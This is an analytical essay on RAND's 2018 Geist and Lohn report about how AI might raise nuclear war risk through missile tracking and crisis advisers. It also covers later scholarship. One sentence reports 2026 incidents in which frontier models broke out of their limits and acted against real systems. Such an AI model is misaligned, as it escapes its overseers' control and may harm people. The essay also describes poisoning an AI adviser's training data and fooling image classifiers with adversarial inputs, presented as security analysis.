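# RAND's 2018 Geist and Lohn report on AI and the risk of nuclear war

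## How the report was made and the ideas it uses

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, is a short paper from the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation that has studied nuclear deterrence since the late 1940s. Geist and Lohn argue that by 2040 AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls a weapon. States may fear that an enemy can find the forces they would use to retaliate, and leaders may trust AI advice that is wrong or that an adversary has manipulated.

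Geist is a historian with a doctorate in Russian history. Lohn is an electrical engineer who had used AI to route drones and identify whale calls, according to a RAND profile republished by the World Economic Forum (2018). They wrote the paper for Security 2040, a programme that RAND's president, Michael Rich, launched to look for security threats two decades ahead. RAND's brochure for the programme, *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, presents the paper alongside two others, one on 3D printing and one on the quickening pace of life. RAND funded the paper from supporters' gifts and its own operating income, so no client had asked for a particular conclusion. But the programme's declared goal was to alert policymakers to risks, and a paper concluding that AI would change very little would not have suited that goal well.

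### Deterrence and the three kinds of stability

The whole argument depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both had it on such a scale that an all-out attack by either would have destroyed both societies. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Geist and Lohn stress that MAD was a condition both superpowers would gladly have escaped, not a strategy.

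Threatening only all-out nuclear war would have been a poor strategy for the United States. If the Soviet Union had used its larger conventional forces to invade western Europe, Washington would have had to choose between giving in and being destroyed along with its enemy, and Moscow could have guessed that it would give in. American strategists therefore developed the doctrine of assured retaliation, which relies on the prospect that any attack will meet an effective response scaled to the attack. Geist and Lohn draw here on RAND's *Deterrence* (2008), a history of the organisation's own research on the subject.

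Allies also had to believe the promise, and convincing them takes more than deterring an enemy. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, said that deterring the Russians took five per cent credibility and convincing the Europeans took ninety-five. The United States built an enormous arsenal partly to convince its allies, but the arsenal's size led Soviet leaders to suspect it was meant for a first strike. Geist and Lohn distinguish assurance (convincing allies that the guarantee is real) from reassurance (convincing adversaries that they are safe as long as they refrain from provocation), and increasing one can easily reduce the other.

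Geist and Lohn define strategic stability as a condition in which adversaries have no significant incentive to act provocatively. They divide it into three kinds by time scale. First-strike stability concerns surprise attacks, and it holds when no state can launch one without serious fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability concerns confrontations such as those over Berlin and Cuba in the early 1960s, and it holds when the parties can prevent or manage escalation. Arms race stability concerns long-term competition, and it holds when neither side has a military advantage it can exploit, so neither is driven to build up its forces.

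RAND had used first-strike stability as a measure for decades. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) applied it to the American and Soviet arsenals and found that cutting the number of weapons alone does little to improve stability, because the types of weapon and how a state bases them matter more than the totals. A technology for finding hidden missiles could therefore matter a great deal, even if nobody built another warhead.

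A measure that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken another. Overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, because the attacker has no hope of escaping it. But it is dangerous in a crisis, when leaders are under pressure not to back down, nuclear forces are being moved to signal resolve, and somebody may misread a signal or a sensor. In 1983 a malfunctioning Soviet warning system reported an American attack that did not exist. An automatic response tied to that warning would have started a nuclear war. The Soviet leadership seems to have recognized this danger. It reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", that would launch the surviving missiles if it lost contact with the political leadership after an attack, but then chose a version called Perimetr, which passes launch authority to officers in the field and still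 needs a human to act.

Other writers use "strategic stability" more narrowly. A Carnegie Endowment (2013) essay quotes Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in arms talks with Russia, as saying that in its narrowest usage the term means no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Geist and Lohn count any significant incentive to provoke as instability. Their article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same month, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist 2018), went further and required that governments not feel tempted to use nuclear threats or coercion. The world has probably never met that standard. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that the United States pursued nuclear coercion alongside stability, and that Thomas Schelling, the strategist most associated with strategic stability, recommended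 both.

Geist and Lohn acknowledge that defining strategic stability broadly makes it easier for AI to undermine it. AI would have to make nuclear war winnable to end MAD, but it could undermine strategic stability just by casting doubt on retaliation at some level of conflict. They add that nine states now have nuclear weapons and are involved in several overlapping rivalries. An American system for tracking a minor power's missiles may alarm Russia and China, who can imagine it growing into a threat to their own missiles.

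### The three workshops

RAND gathered its material at three workshops in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica on 1 May. The organisers assumed that the world's political order is easier to predict than AI is, so they began with politics and gave the participants four stories of worsening conflict:

- New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, collapses, and Russia gains a significant lead by the early 2030s.
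- China gradually builds up to parity with the United States and Russia.
- Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, and succeeds.
- A collapsing North Korean regime lashes out at South Korea, Japan and China.

The participants worked out what forces each state would have and then looked for AI applications it might want. They assumed weapons much like those already in development, because armed forces buy weapons slowly, while AI can advance much faster. They seemed to agree that advanced AI would probably make a future standoff less stable, though they proposed that every destabilising technology has a stabilising counter. Part of the first story came true when New START expired in February 2026. In *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, a newsletter RAND sent that day, its analyst Kingston Reif warned that both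 countries might now plan for the worst or deploy more weapons.

The San Francisco workshop, on 25 May, had the strongest AI contingent. Of its 19 participants, seven described themselves as working in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither. They split into groups to discuss whether AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group dominated by nuclear-security experts concluded that it could. Another group disagreed. It included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot detect. This group argued that most machine learning is inherently open to deception, so a state could always find ways to hide its launchers.

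The San Francisco groups also disagreed about AI that advises leaders in a crisis. Some participants wanted to leave crisis decisions strictly to humans, and others thought that was unrealistic.

The participants ended by discussing how to control military AI. They seemed to agree that the treaties and norms that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons would not transfer to it, because the technologies are too different. They suggested monitoring the equipment around the AI instead, such as the aircraft and satellites that carry sensors. Several AI researchers thought hardware was the likely bottleneck in developing AI, because the shortage of skilled people was temporary and training data would matter less as simulations improved. Only a few factories made components such as graphics processing units, the chips that train neural networks, so states might be able to control AI through the supply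 of chips. Many other participants were sceptical. Geist and Lohn do not give the sceptics' reasons, although this was one of the few concrete proposals of the day.

Policy practitioners dominated the last workshop, held in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Eight of the 15 participants focused on nuclear issues, five focused on AI, mostly AI policy, and two knew how the military buys its equipment. They included officials from the US Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. When asked how they would defeat an AI that hunted for missiles, they proposed attacking its sensors and communications rather than the AI itself. They reached no consensus on the deception techniques that had impressed the San Francisco group. Geist and Lohn suggest this may be because most of them did not know the technical details.

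The Arlington participants also saw many vulnerabilities in American plans to modernise the nuclear "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, but no obviously better alternative. One subgroup imagined an AI that would serve as an arms control regime, monitoring compliance and ruling on violations with no human input. Most participants doubted that anyone could or should apply arms control to AI. They found some of the measures it might require, such as interning AI researchers, unacceptable.

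### How far AI might progress, and three camps of experts

Geist and Lohn describe four paths for AI up to 2040. Progress might level off once current techniques mature, for instance because computer hardware stops improving. It might continue in small, dull steps that add up to astonishing progress over two decades, which they call arguably the most plausible reading of recent trends. In a "limited breakout", AI would improve suddenly, perhaps because a program rewrote itself until it reached the limits of its hardware, but would still fall short of humans in some respects. Or machines might become superintelligent and far surpass people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought this could take only hours or minutes once an AI began improving itself.

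Geist and Lohn then sort expert opinion into three camps and pair these with the possible futures in a table. The table combines steady progress and limited breakout into one future, because by 2040 the two would look much the same to a nuclear planner.

| Camp | Stalled progress ("AI winter") | Steady progress or limited breakout | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Likely | Too little data, and problems too complex, even for advanced AI | Unlikely, but probably safer than humans |
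| Alarmists | Unlikely | Barely working algorithms would frighten adversaries and might fail in use | Inevitable in the end, and likely to destroy humanity |
| Subversionists | No fixed view | Adversaries could make AI fail disastrously, or could take comfort from being able to | Beyond both trickery and human control |

Complacents tended to be people who worked on the technology. They doubted that an AI would ever reliably tell real launchers from decoys. They also tended to think that a machine could beat humans at judging nuclear escalation only if it could beat them at everything, because the task is so broad.

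The Alarmists hold two separate views. The first is that AI, or the mere belief in it, will make a state fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so that it either attacks early or builds more weapons. The second is that no algorithm should have any part in nuclear decisions. Some participants had worked on earlier attempts at such algorithms and were uncomfortable with how inept the algorithms were. But a person could accept that AI endangers a state's missiles and still welcome a good AI adviser.

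The Subversionists' point that AI can be fooled could mean a lower or a higher risk of war. A state can worry less about its missiles if it trusts its ability to fool the enemy's tracking AI, but confidence that it can fool the enemy's warning AI may lead it to decide that a first strike would work.

Geist and Lohn set aside two extreme futures. In one, AI stalls and the nuclear balance stays roughly as it was. In the other, superintelligence arrives and either saves humanity from nuclear war or destroys humanity, with nuclear weapons as only one of many possible means. They focus instead on AI that outperforms humans at many hard tasks but still makes mistakes, and they expect the danger to come from those mistakes.

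AI in late 2026 fits that description, and the forecast still has 14 years to run. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 82 per cent of those who answered the cyber questions, mostly cybersecurity experts, judged that AI agents already match human experts at specific cyber tasks. In several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, frontier models broke out of their limits and acted against real systems. But today's systems still have gaps in reliability and forget old tasks when they train on new data.

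Geist and Lohn's case for ignoring stalled progress is the weaker of the two, since they concede that a plateau might come only after large advances and bring most of the same problems. Their case for ignoring superintelligence holds for a world that already has one, but it doesn't cover the years before, when a nuclear state might believe that its rival was about to build one. Throughout the rest of the report, they insist that beliefs of this kind can start wars. RAND now covers superintelligence. Its page on current research, *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence. Geist also co-wrote, with Predd, Baker and others, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), which is about how to prepare for AI that transforms society.

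### How much the experts' agreement is worth

The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. This probably helped serving officials to speak freely, but it also prevents readers from knowing whose judgement they are relying on. The three meetings had 50 places in total, so fewer than 50 people took part if anyone attended more than once. Geist and Lohn report no vote or questionnaire, and they do not say how many participants held each view.

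That makes their claims of agreement hard to weigh. Early in the paper, participants "appeared to agree" that advanced AI could severely compromise strategic stability, though not on how or why. In the conclusion, Geist and Lohn drop "appeared" and write that participants "overall" agreed that AI has significant potential to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040. Yet the Complacents, one of only three camps, expected AI's effect on the nuclear balance to be negligible. "Overall" may mean "most of them", or the Complacents may have accepted that AI had the potential but doubted that anyone would realise it. Geist and Lohn do not explain, but they admit that the workshops probably drew people with an unusual interest in AI safety, and that the Complacents may have been underrepresented as a result.

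The Santa Monica workshop was also set up in a way that would mostly turn up dangers. All four stories described a worsening conflict, and participants had to find AI that a nuclear state in such a conflict might want. The dangers may still be real, and workshops are a reasonable way to discover how something might go wrong, but they are a bad way to measure how many experts think it will.

In the 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 42 of the 111 respondents from the US national-security community answered the questions on nuclear weapons. Of those 42, 76 per cent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 per cent, about five people, expected no significant change. So the Complacents still exist, but they are a small minority in this sample. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and they warn that people who already think AI is important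 may be over-represented, much as Geist and Lohn had warned about their own workshops. The respondents also disagreed in their written comments about whether AI might strengthen deterrence, so an expected effect was not necessarily a harmful one.

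## The first case: finding and destroying mobile missiles

The first of Geist and Lohn's two cases applies the worry about second-strike capability to mobile launchers, the road or rail vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles. Missiles were once fairly safe in hardened silos. As warheads became accurate enough to destroy silos, the nuclear powers moved weapons to places where an enemy would first have to find them. The United States relied on submarines. Russia and China have submarines too, but they also depend heavily on mobile launchers.

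An attacker can try to destroy these launchers at their bases before they disperse. Once they disperse, the attacker must either track each one constantly or bombard whole patrol areas with nuclear weapons, which is practical only if it can narrow the areas down. During the Cold War, American planners combined bombardment with intelligence about how the Soviet Union moved its missiles. They also tried AI in a late-1980s project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which sought to use expert systems (programs that follow rules supplied by human specialists) to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews.

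Mobile missiles are hard to find. Once an enemy finds them, they are easy to destroy, as the strategist Paul Bracken pointed out in The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War*. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces carried out roughly 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 43 days, and aircrews reported destroying about eighty. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) quotes the official survey of the air war, which could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on infrared or radar. Loss notes that other scholars consider the campaign a poor guide to a modern hunt for mobile missiles.

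AI might help find mobile missiles by recognising launchers automatically and combining data from many sensors. Geist and Lohn called these tasks "forbiddingly difficult" in 2018 but thought AI could plausibly do them by 2040.

The sensors have improved a great deal. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain that ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land only about 30 per cent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be extremely expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a fleet of 21 radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and even that fleet could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE has since launched 18 small radar satellites that cost $5–10 million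 each. Each one surveys roughly a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs would have, but hundreds or thousands of them could watch the ground persistently. They would produce far more images than human analysts could look at, so finding launchers in them would require machine learning.

### Flight time and the RAND model

Even perfect knowledge of a launcher's position goes out of date while the weapon is in the air. Geist and Lohn report some results from a RAND model of this problem, which accounted for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons and the radius within which they destroy a launcher. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to be highly confident of destroying one launcher. An attacker firing nuclear cruise missiles from close by would need only one or two. Even conventional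 weapons might work if the flight lasted just a few minutes.

The model comes from unpublished RAND research by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, so outsiders cannot check it. Geist and Lohn do not state the launcher's speed, the road layout or what probability of destruction counts as high.

Flight time matters so much because the area a launcher could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from RAND. A launcher moving at 30 km/h covers half a kilometre a minute. If it can go in any direction, it must be somewhere in a circle whose radius is its speed (v) multiplied by the time since the last sighting (t), so the area is π(vt)².

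| Minutes since last sighting | Farthest it could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 km | about 7 square km |
| 10 | 5 km | about 79 square km |
| 30 | 15 km | about 707 square km |

If a launcher can move in any direction, ten times the delay means a hundred times the area it could be in. A launcher that has to stay on a single road is much easier to hit, because the stretch of road it could be on grows only in proportion to the delay. Fetter and Sankaran cite published estimates that destroying a launcher confined to one road would take between several warheads and a dozen, and that it would take at least several dozen if the launcher could use several roads or drive off them after a warning.

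These numbers are much higher than RAND's, and flight time probably explains part of the gap. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that long-range ballistic missiles fly for 20 to 40 minutes. In the simple geometry, going from ten minutes to twenty quadruples the area the launcher could be in. The attacker could in principle send the missile a new position on the way, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive one, for fear that an enemy would interfere with the signal. Cruise missiles from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach strategic targets inside Russia or China, so RAND's most alarming result, the figure of one or two cruise missiles, applies only to an attacker who is already close. Better image recognition or more satellites would not change this. Geist and Lohn also say that the attacking forces must be very near the launchers even if the AI that tracks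 them is quite sophisticated.

### Why a tracker need only seem to work

Geist and Lohn's central claim does not depend on the tracker succeeding. They argue that AI may be dangerous because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". A state that fears for its launchers cannot inspect the enemy's software to find out how good it is, and it cannot be sure that an enemy able to attack does not intend to. It may therefore react as the Alarmists predicted, by building more weapons or attacking early.

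A state has reasons to want a system that can track an adversary's mobile missiles even if it never plans to attack. An adversary that believes its missiles are exposed may back down in a crisis or avoid one altogether. The threat would be more believable if conventional weapons could destroy the missiles, since a leader can more plausibly threaten to use those than to start a nuclear war. But the pressure on the adversary could also lead to nuclear war. The threatened state might launch early, retaliate after a failed disarming strike, or fire by accident because its forces were on alert.

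Having the attacker's forces near the launchers makes all of this worse. The attacker would have only minutes to strike, so it would feel pressure to act when it could. The defender would see weapons gathering around its borders and might conclude that it was in a "use it or lose it" situation. Fear of the other side could lead either one to start a war that neither wanted.

Geist and Lohn also suggest that a nearly effective tracker might be more dangerous than one that already works. This is less convincing, because a state that knew its enemy could destroy all its missiles would also have every reason to launch them early. The suggestion makes more sense from the attacker's side. A leader who trusts an unreliable tracker may order a strike that fails and brings retaliation, whereas nobody would be tempted to strike using a tracker known to be hopeless. Similar misplaced confidence has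 already appeared in testing. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles, trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a confidence level of 90 per cent.

Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements not to base or deploy weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Greater distance means a longer flight time, and even a few extra minutes give a launcher time to move, which greatly enlarges the area to search. Because such an agreement would limit visible equipment such as aircraft and missile batteries, verifying it would not require inspecting algorithms. But Geist and Lohn do not say what the distance should be or how anyone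 would verify it for submarines, which can carry cruise missiles and are designed to stay hidden. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) also raises negotiation as a way to keep retaliatory forces viable, alongside stronger deterrence and more attention to defences. It predicts that new sensors and data analysis will threaten submarines as well as mobile missiles.

### Status-6 and Sarmat

Geist and Lohn offer two Russian examples of a state changing its nuclear forces because of capabilities it only fears. One is Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous thermonuclear warhead. In November 2015 Russian television cameras lingered on a supposedly secret briefing slide about it for President Vladimir Putin. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. Submarines would release the drone in the Arctic, and it would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h, avoid American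 defences by itself and destroy part of the US coast. It has to be autonomous because communicating under water is difficult. Geist and Lohn think the Russians probably meant it as a last resort for retaliation after an American first strike, but Western observers saw it as a doomsday machine.

The second example is the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that carries several warheads. Around 2000, Moscow expected to scrap its big silo missiles and rely on mobile ones. According to Geist and Lohn, it changed its mind because it feared the United States could find the mobile missiles. Silos are easy to locate, so Russia may have to launch the missiles in them before enemy warheads arrive. Russia would therefore move towards launch under attack, a policy of firing while an attack is still under way, which puts leaders under great pressure to fire early on a warning that may be false. Russia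 also planned a defence called Mozyr, which would make incoming warheads explode slightly away from the silo. Geist and Lohn doubt that the silo would survive without it.

Both examples support the general idea that states arm themselves against things they fear an enemy may be able to do, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Geist and Lohn trace Status-6 to Russian worries about American missile defences and counterforce, meaning attacks aimed at nuclear weapons. The drone uses AI to get around those defences. The contract for the submarine built to carry it dates from June 2012, and construction began in July 2014, according to Lrytas' *Rusija atlieka naujo povandeninio laivo, skirto leisti branduolinius dronus, bandymus* (2026). AI that could hunt missiles was a distant prospect then. For the Sarmat, Geist and Lohn cite a debate among Russian military analysts about how vulnerable their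 forces were. At least some Russian analysts were apparently not frightened, since the only article they list from that debate has a title that, in their translation, describes the idea of a non-nuclear disarming strike as dubious.

Status-6 does fit a related argument by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*: the more a state fears for its ability to retaliate, the more willing it will be to accept risky kinds of autonomy. They say such a state might want, for example, torpedoes that evade defences by themselves, and warn that uncrewed nuclear weapons could get out of control or be hacked.

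The drone, which Russia now calls Poseidon, is close to entering service. Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. The Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry the drone, was on sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026 (Nilsen, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, 2026). *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article from late October that draws on the Russian newspaper Izvestia, says that tests of the drone continue and that the navy may receive the Khabarovsk within a year or two. The experts it cites expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030.

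### Whether anyone could find every launcher

The best-known argument that tracking mobile missiles is becoming feasible is *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), published a year before Geist and Lohn's paper. In it, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated how well American sensors could watch North Korea's roads. According to Loss's summary, they found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight radar drones, four of them flying inside North Korean airspace, could watch about 97 per cent continuously.

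Fifty satellite passes a day means one every 29 minutes on average, long enough for a launcher at 30 km/h to travel more than 14 km. The plan therefore depends more on drones than on satellites, and drones are hard to use against a bigger power. Fetter and Sankaran point out that aircraft cannot operate over an enemy's territory in peacetime and are vulnerable to air defences in war. Russia is also vastly larger than North Korea. Loss objects that Lieber and Press assume any launcher a sensor sees will be recognised. People hope to use AI for this step of turning raw images into targets.

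Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argue that AI can't do this job well enough. Pictures of missile launchers are much rarer than pictures of trucks, so a program that learns from them can score well while hardly ever reporting a launcher. If one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher, a program that calls everything a truck is right 99.99 per cent of the time but finds no launchers. Adding artificial pictures of launchers to the training data helps the program find more of them, but it then mistakes more trucks for launchers, and an attacker would waste warheads on the trucks. The enemy can also disguise its launchers or tamper with the training data. Nobody can test the system on its real task, a nuclear first strike. Loss and Johnson also cite a general result from machine-learning theory that some error always remains when a program works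 with imperfect data.

Loss and Johnson's claim that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples has aged badly. It was a fair description of the image-recognition programs of 2019 but is a poor basis for a forecast to 2040. The theory of irreducible error also shows only that some error remains, not that it must be large. But even a small error rate matters in a disarming strike. Suppose an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher. Against 50 launchers, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying them all. These odds lend some support to Loss and Johnson's view that the prospect of even one surviving warhead would make any leader hesitate.

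They still concede much of what Geist and Lohn claimed. A leader, especially one with too much faith in missile defence, might judge an imperfect capability good enough to order a strike. States with small arsenals would find it hard to believe American assurances that AI was not aimed at their weapons. They might respond by letting local commanders decide when to launch, or by keeping warheads next to missiles. Both responses make an accidental or hasty launch more likely.

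Zachary Kallenborn replied three weeks later in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019). He accepts that AI is unlikely to threaten retaliatory forces from day to day but argues that an attacker needs only a brief window in which it knows where they are. Spies who steal plans, drones that watch bases, and human analysts who check what the AI flags could all help find them. Swarms of cheap autonomous drones could carry different sensors, which would reduce false alarms. Kallenborn also notes that neither side would know in a crisis whether the window was open. Moscow might see American bombers disperse and wonder whether Washington feared an attack or was preparing one.

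Human checking answers Loss and Johnson's complaint about false alarms, but it takes time, as Kallenborn admits, and a launcher keeps moving while analysts consult other images. The attacker also has to be able to strike every launcher at once, along with any submarines the target state has. A more plausible opportunity may come before the missiles leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that satellites could spot a state preparing to move them out, and that an attacker who thought war was imminent might then want to strike.

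Kallenborn proposes building more decoys and feeding the enemy's AI false data. One of the groups at RAND's San Francisco workshop also expected states to protect their launchers by fooling the enemy's AI. Some tricks are cheaper than building fake launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like a common semi-truck, and Fetter and Sankaran judge that even with the sharpest satellite images, no one could have told it from the hundreds of thousands of real trucks. A state could also set up hundreds of cheap transmitters for each genuine transmitter and use AI to generate the false signals. Researchers have repeatedly fooled image-recognition systems without access to their inner workings, and in 2020 one group defeated 13 recently proposed defences. A state may not reveal its best tricks in peacetime, which makes it hard for the attacker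 to know whether its tracker would work in a war.

Horowitz and colleagues come closest to Geist and Lohn's position. They write that automation may enable better attacks on nuclear forces, "or more likely yet, be seen to enable" them, and they stress that a disarming strike would need real-time tracking. So several writers who doubt the capability still accept the danger of misperception. Their agreement makes Geist and Lohn's claim more credible, but the claim is hard to test. Evidence that trackers work badly doesn't refute it, because frightened leaders may not believe that evidence. Evidence about what Russian and Chinese leaders think AI can do would settle the matter, but neither Geist and Lohn nor their critics have much of it.

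Recent work mostly suggests that mobile launchers would survive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that even if an attacker knew every launcher's position, the launchers would have moved by the time it sent the information to its weapons and the weapons arrived. It predicts that the danger will be greatest early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well it works. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable state should be able to counter persistent surveillance through concealment and deception. But they are unsure whether governments will consider that enough or will also build more nuclear weapons, which is the arms race that Geist and Lohn feared.

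*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) is an interview, published in March, with two analysts who had written about AI and mutual assured destruction for *Foreign Affairs*. They think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. Lalwani said that destroying a rival's whole arsenal in one strike would require pinpointing all its weapons, including submarines and mobile launchers, so finding the launchers alone would not disarm Russia or China.

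AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees with the sceptics that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because an attacker cannot locate all the launchers and submarines and lacks missiles fast and precise enough to destroy silos in time. But it argues that research done with AI's help could change this by the mid-2030s. This is a stronger challenge to the sceptics than another claim about image recognition, because most of their estimates assume roughly today's missiles and sensors. Faster weapons would shrink the area a launcher could reach before they arrived, though the designs now in development would not shrink it by much. Fetter and Sankaran cite modelling by Cameron Tracy and David Wright in which a hypersonic glider covers 6,000 km in about 19 minutes, compared with 25 for an ordinary warhead. A launcher moving at 30 km/h could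 still drive nearly 10 km in 19 minutes.

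## The second case: AI as an adviser in a nuclear crisis

In Geist and Lohn's second case, AI advises leaders who must decide whether to escalate a conflict or launch nuclear weapons, but it has no connection to the missiles. Leaders already rely on simulations and data analysis. An AI adviser would be a more capable decision support system, which is software that informs or advises people but does not act.

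Geist and Lohn began their forecast with games. In 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the world champion at Go. Go is far simpler than nuclear war, because players take turns and the rules define every move. DeepMind was by then working on StarCraft, a computer game in which players manage supplies, bases and armies, and the possible moves are hard to specify. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would outplay humans at some parts of military wargames. Commanders would then probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of human advisers.

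That trust might be unjustified, because the rules of a wargame are somebody's guess about how war works. A program that wins the game has only learned to play well under those rules.

The workshop participants seemed to split by age over whether to let AI advise on nuclear war. Geist and Lohn suggest that the people in charge by 2040 would be more comfortable giving up some control, after years of letting AI choose their driving routes and answer simple emails. They admit that this evidence is anecdotal. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, is more hopeful about the young. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he argues that people who use algorithms every day should be better at judging what algorithms can do. He and Lauren Kahn had found overconfidence among people with little knowledge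 or experience of AI. But nobody has everyday experience of nuclear crises, so familiarity with AI may not help much in one.

Soldiers have already put too much trust in a much simpler system. Early in the Iraq war, in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that the crews had the final say on firing but believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias. People can also trust an algorithm too little, because after seeing it make a mistake they lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person.

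### Missing data and a hostile audience

Geist and Lohn see two main obstacles to building a good adviser. One is that there has never been a nuclear exchange, so AI has no real examples to learn from. Simulations and exercises might fill part of the gap, and human advisers have no experience of nuclear war either. But some of what an adviser needs to know may not show up in any data. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing a first strike can look much like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to launch under attack. The state's leaders may not have decided yet what they will do.

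The other obstacle is that an enemy in a nuclear crisis wants the software to fail, whereas everyone involved in navigation or scheduling usually wants it to work. The Subversionists worried about this, and Geist and Lohn describe several ways an enemy could sabotage the software. It could hack the system and alter the input data, the advice or the display. It could also corrupt the data the AI learns from, perhaps through an insider, or by deliberately behaving in ways that set a false precedent.

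An enemy could also manipulate what the system observes. Researchers have made a program put images in any category they chose, using changes too small for a person to notice. Fooling a nuclear adviser would probably be harder, because the enemy might have to move its forces in a particular pattern, or release statements in a particular order, without knowing what else the adviser was taking into account. But the enemy would not need access to the system, so good computer security would not be enough to prevent the attack. Testing would help only against attacks the testers could imagine.

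These weaknesses could lead to war if either side holds a mistaken belief about the adviser. Its owner may believe that it works when it doesn't. Geist and Lohn consider this the more harmful mistake here, whereas with missile tracking they worried about the enemy overestimating the technology. An enemy may also believe that it can fool the adviser. It might strike first because it thinks it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI would judge harmless while the missiles were on their way.

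Only a reckless attacker would act on that second belief. The attacker could not test the trick on the real system, and even if it worked, it would only delay retaliation, because submarines at sea could still fire after the warheads landed. The danger is greatest for a state that depends on launching before enemy warheads arrive, as Geist and Lohn feared Russia would with its Sarmat missiles.

### VRYAN

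An early example of a strategic adviser was VRYAN, a computer program the KGB developed to compare the strength of the two superpowers. Its name was an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The program was meant to notify Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive military superiority. Horowitz and colleagues describe it using a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board.

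By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders increasingly suspected that the United States was seeking such superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted this suspicion, and VRYAN's assessments then reinforced it. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more willing to believe a calculation. Their fears peaked in 1983 during NATO's Able Archer exercise, when they allegedly put their forces on higher alert because they thought the exercise might be the start of a real attack.

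Soviet officers skewed VRYAN's data without any enemy tampering, by reporting what their superiors already believed. Geist and Lohn leave this problem out of their account of subversion. It is hard to know how much the program added to the leaders' existing fears. But a modern AI adviser would also depend on reports from people who want to please their superiors, and more computing power would not fix that.

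### How AI might make war less likely

The 1983 false alarm is Geist and Lohn's main example of what better software could prevent. Soviet satellites falsely indicated five American missile launches. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he correctly reported a malfunction. More reliable warning systems would make a policy of launch under attack less dangerous.

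Petrov's case also supports caution about AI, since a person corrected the machine's mistake. An officer with more faith in the system might have passed the warning on. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the screen should have shown only the flash that the satellites detected, so that Petrov could interpret it himself.

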